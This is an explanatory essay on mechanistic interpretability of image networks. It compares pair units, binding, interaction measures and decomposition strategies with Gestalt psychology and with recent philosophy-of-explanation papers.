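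The pair unit is one part of the network, but it responds to an arrangement of two parts of the picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the "vehicle" of a representation, which is the thing inside the network that carries the information, and its "content", which is what the information is about. A simple vehicle can have complex content, so we can divide a network into parts without having to divide what it perceives into parts. InceptionV1's curve detectors are an example, since their weights specify where each short line has to be.

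Wertheimer's stronger claim requires more than a pair unit, because the response to patch A must itself depend on B. Attention can produce this. Let a be a number that the network computes from patch A alone, and let r be 1 if B lies to its right and 0 otherwise. A later layer could replace a with

a′ = a + c · r

where c is a fixed weight. The value for patch A now differs between AB and BA, although A's own pixels are identical. Researchers have observed this kind of influence in face-trained transformers, where a new nose changed how the network represented the untouched eyes and mouth. It is then misleading to label the later activation "detects A" and stop there, but the process is still a mechanism that someone can write down.

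Koffka's reply to an objection suggests that he could have accepted an explanation that starts from a network's pixels and follows the calculation forward. Critics might ask why swapping the two grey squares changes what people see if wholes determine their parts. Koffka agreed that the arrangement of the stimuli determines what people see. He denied only that separate sensations come first and then combine, and the explanation from pixels does not need separate sensations either.

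People's perception of a small detail can depend on context far from it. *The Irreducibility of Vision* (Herzog, 2022) describes a task in which people see two short lines away from the centre of their gaze and judge whether one is slightly to the left or right of the other. Drawing a square around the lines makes the task much harder, but adding three more squares on each side makes it almost as easy as with no squares. The row of squares is between 500 and 1,000 times as wide as the offset being judged.

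Herzog reports that models which pass information only from small detectors to larger ones, including deep networks, fail to reproduce this effect. The models that do reproduce it explicitly group the elements and let later stages influence earlier ones. These models, too, are made of components that researchers can study. The experiment is therefore good evidence against one kind of mechanism, but it does not rule out every mechanism.

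### The binding problem

The practical weakness of pair units is that a network would need a great many of them. With 100 kinds of patch, there are 10,000 ordered pairs. The sixteen pieces of a visual anagram can appear in about 21 trillion orders, so no network could keep a separate unit for each. A network needs some way to combine familiar parts in new arrangements.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, treat this as a general weakness of neural networks. The binding problem is the difficulty of combining information spread across a network so that the right features go together. Suppose a network has separate units for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple beside a green pear activates all four, and so does a green apple beside a red pear. The two-patch problem is similar, but involves order instead of colour and shape.

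Greff and colleagues divide the problem into three tasks: separating the input into objects, keeping their features apart inside the network, and using the objects to reason about new situations. They considered calling the resulting representations "gestalts", but chose "objects" because it is more familiar. They argue that ordinary networks struggle because their architecture and weights, which stay fixed after training, largely determine where information goes.

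Convolutional networks can partly represent which features belong together, since "red" and "apple" can be active at the same position in their feature maps. Averaging each map over the whole image removes that information, unless earlier units have combined the two features. Transformers can represent it more flexibly through attention, which adapts to each image.

This flexibility makes a transformer harder to explain. A class circuit may show that an attention head matters for recognising an elephant, but the head can connect different patches in every photograph. To explain how the network binds an elephant's parts together, researchers would have to go beyond listing connections and describe the rule by which the head selects patches.

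### What the best image would show

If a researcher visualises the pair unit and the optimiser works perfectly, the resulting image is AB. It shows both parts in the right order, whereas a list of parts would not show the order. But other units could produce the same image.

| Unit | AB | BA | A alone, on the left | B alone, on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding unit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
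| Order-blind unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The adding unit's response increases by half a point for each correctly placed patch, so its response to the whole is the sum of its responses to the parts. The order-blind unit requires one A and one B, in either order. AB and BA therefore both maximise its response, but a single run of the optimiser would show only one of them.

To tell the pair unit from the adding unit, the researcher can measure how far the response to the whole departs from a sum. If f is the unit's activation, the measure is

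interaction = f(AB) − f(A alone) − f(B alone) + f(blank)

All three units give 0 for a blank image, so the interaction is 1 for the pair unit and the order-blind unit, and 0 for the adding unit. The researcher can tell the pair unit from the order-blind unit by testing BA. Five images are enough to distinguish the three units, but the visualisation alone is not.

Psychologists use a similar comparison to measure how arrangement affects people's perception. In *Neural Signatures of the Configural Superiority Effect and Fundamental Emergent Features*, Costa, Orsten-Hooge and colleagues (2018) define emergent features by the advantage an added element gives, the same advantage Biscione and Bowers looked for in networks.

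Visualising a whole channel can hide the arrangement even more. Suppose the pair unit's filter slides along a row of six patches and the optimiser maximises its total response. The best row is ABABAB, which contains AB three times. For a filter that detects BA, the best row is BABABA. Both rows show the same stripes, shifted by one patch, and contain both orders, so a reader could hardly tell from either picture which order matters. The scattered patches of skin in pictures of bell peppers could arise in the same way, even if the network does use some arrangement. Maximising the response at a single position would avoid the repetition.

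### Taking a network apart

Philosophers who discuss wholes in this field often mean the whole network, but explaining a whole network is different from explaining the perception of a whole figure. A complete account of a BagNet would show that it ignores the arrangement of distant parts, while an account of the pair unit would explain how the unit recognises an arrangement, even though it would cover very little of a network.

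In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) criticise the "divide-and-conquer" strategy, their term for choosing a separate explanation method for each situation, such as one that highlights the pixels behind a particular decision. They think that isolated results do not add up to an understanding of how a network works, though they do not object to taking the network apart.

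In one example, a typographic attack, CLIP mistook an apple labelled "phone" for a phone. A method that highlighted the label would show that it mattered but not why. Researchers who studied the model systematically found that the mistake happens because some of its units respond both to pictures and to text.

Kästner and Crook want researchers to work more like biologists, in three coordinated steps: dividing a function into smaller ones (decomposition), assigning each to a component (localisation), and rebuilding the system from what they have learned (recomposition). Their main example is InceptionV1's curve circuit, which the researchers who studied it rebuilt by hand.

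Rebuilding the whole from its parts is the step most likely to reveal that the analysis has missed a relation between them. A version of the two-patch network rebuilt using only the numbers of As and Bs could not distinguish AB from BA. In his lecture, Wertheimer criticised scientists for isolating elements, finding their laws and reassembling them as if that solved the problem. The approach largely worked for curves because the researchers put the lines back in the right positions.

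Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, recommends the same three steps but is more doubtful about how much they can explain. The curve circuit reaches only the fifth of InceptionV1's 22 layers. Large networks often resemble non-decomposable systems, in which each component's behaviour depends heavily on many others. Researchers may be able to explain only small, local mechanisms.

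Interactions between parts make a unit's response harder to describe. Suppose the response depends on which of sixteen parts are present. If the parts simply add up, sixteen numbers describe their effects. If pairs of parts also interact, 120 more are needed. If every combination can have its own effect, a full description needs 65,536 values, and dividing the image into parts has not simplified it. Kästner and Crook reply that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that only serious attempts will show how decomposable a given network is. This is reasonable, but the attempts could fail. For such cases, Rabiza suggests explanations based on the overall pattern of connections.

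### The case for higher-level description

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers, is much more pessimistic. They point out that meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and they think AI models also need to be described at a higher level. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept, then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

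They also argue that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp may be a paragraph long, so the explanation must leave out unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Work on the curve circuit partly supports this argument, because when its investigators rebuilt the circuit from their short account of it, the new version was not robust to changes in colour and texture.

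Their argument from removing layers is less convincing. They note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that the organisation between components matters more than the components. The result shows that models have spare capacity, but not which higher-level description is correct. A pattern of activity for "elephant" also would not explain how a network classifies the same sixteen pieces as an elephant in one arrangement and a wolf in another, even if strengthening the pattern reliably changed the answer.

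Williams and colleagues reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott that mechanistic explanation is not reductionist, because mechanisms exist at many levels. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating only the smallest parts as real. A network likewise has no single correct decomposition, and researchers should judge each decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as a mechanistic method, so some of the disagreement is about what "mechanistic" covers.

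The attention-masking experiments on DINOv2 fit this reply, because they tested an account of how patches exchange information without first explaining every neuron. The single continuous curve feature that Fel, Jacobs and colleagues proposed in 2026 also fits, because it describes the separate curve detectors at a higher level.

The freedom to choose a level is a problem because almost any description might seem useful for something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard called explanatory faithfulness, under which the steps of an explanation must match the activations inside the model, not just its outputs.

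The two patches show the difference. Consider a second unit that ignores Bs and compares the two positions for As:

v = max(0, A_left − A_right)

The value of v is 1 for AB and 0 for BA, AA and BB, the same as the pair unit's output. An explanation based on v would therefore predict the pair unit's output perfectly on all four images but describe the wrong calculation. The error would appear on an image with A on the left and nothing on the right, where v is 1 and the pair unit gives 0.

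### Human terms for a model that sees differently

Wertheimer and Koffka started from experience, and their main evidence was what people reported seeing. A classifier's activations are not evidence of that kind, so saying that a network "sees" a Kanizsa triangle can mean only that it processes the aligned discs in some of the ways it processes a triangle.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three testable conditions that activations must meet to represent a property. For the Kanizsa triangle, the activations would have to carry information about whether the discs line up. The network would also have to use that information, so removing it should make the network worse at a relevant task. Finally, copying the activations into the network while it processes rotated discs should make it respond as though a triangle were there. Most tests of grouping address only the first condition, though the studies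 that disabled attention heads partly address the second.

Descriptions in human terms can also be wrong for a model. If a network identifies peppers by patches of shiny skin, it is false to say that it recognises their shape. Rabiza adds that a network's features may be too subtle or complex for people to understand. Kästner and Crook answer that scientists regularly invent concepts for unfamiliar things. One such concept is the high-low frequency detector, used to describe features in InceptionV1.

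Even new concepts have to be ones that people can learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations always contain some human theory, because they are for human readers. They think the field depends on Explanatory Optimism, their name for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise well. The curve circuit is encouraging evidence for this, but it is small and unusually simple.

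An explanation can be intelligible to people without attributing human perception to the model. "A on the left and B on the right" is ordinary English and describes the pair unit exactly. "It sees the object as a whole" is a further claim that needs its own evidence. Terms such as closure and proximity are useful for coming up with experiments, especially ones that test where a model's responses will differ from people's.

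These terms are not a complete theory of human vision either. Herzog found that the basic Gestalt laws also failed to predict when extra squares would make the small offset easier to see. A network that departs from one of these laws may therefore be departing from a simplified account of human vision, so researchers should compare its responses with people's responses to the same images.
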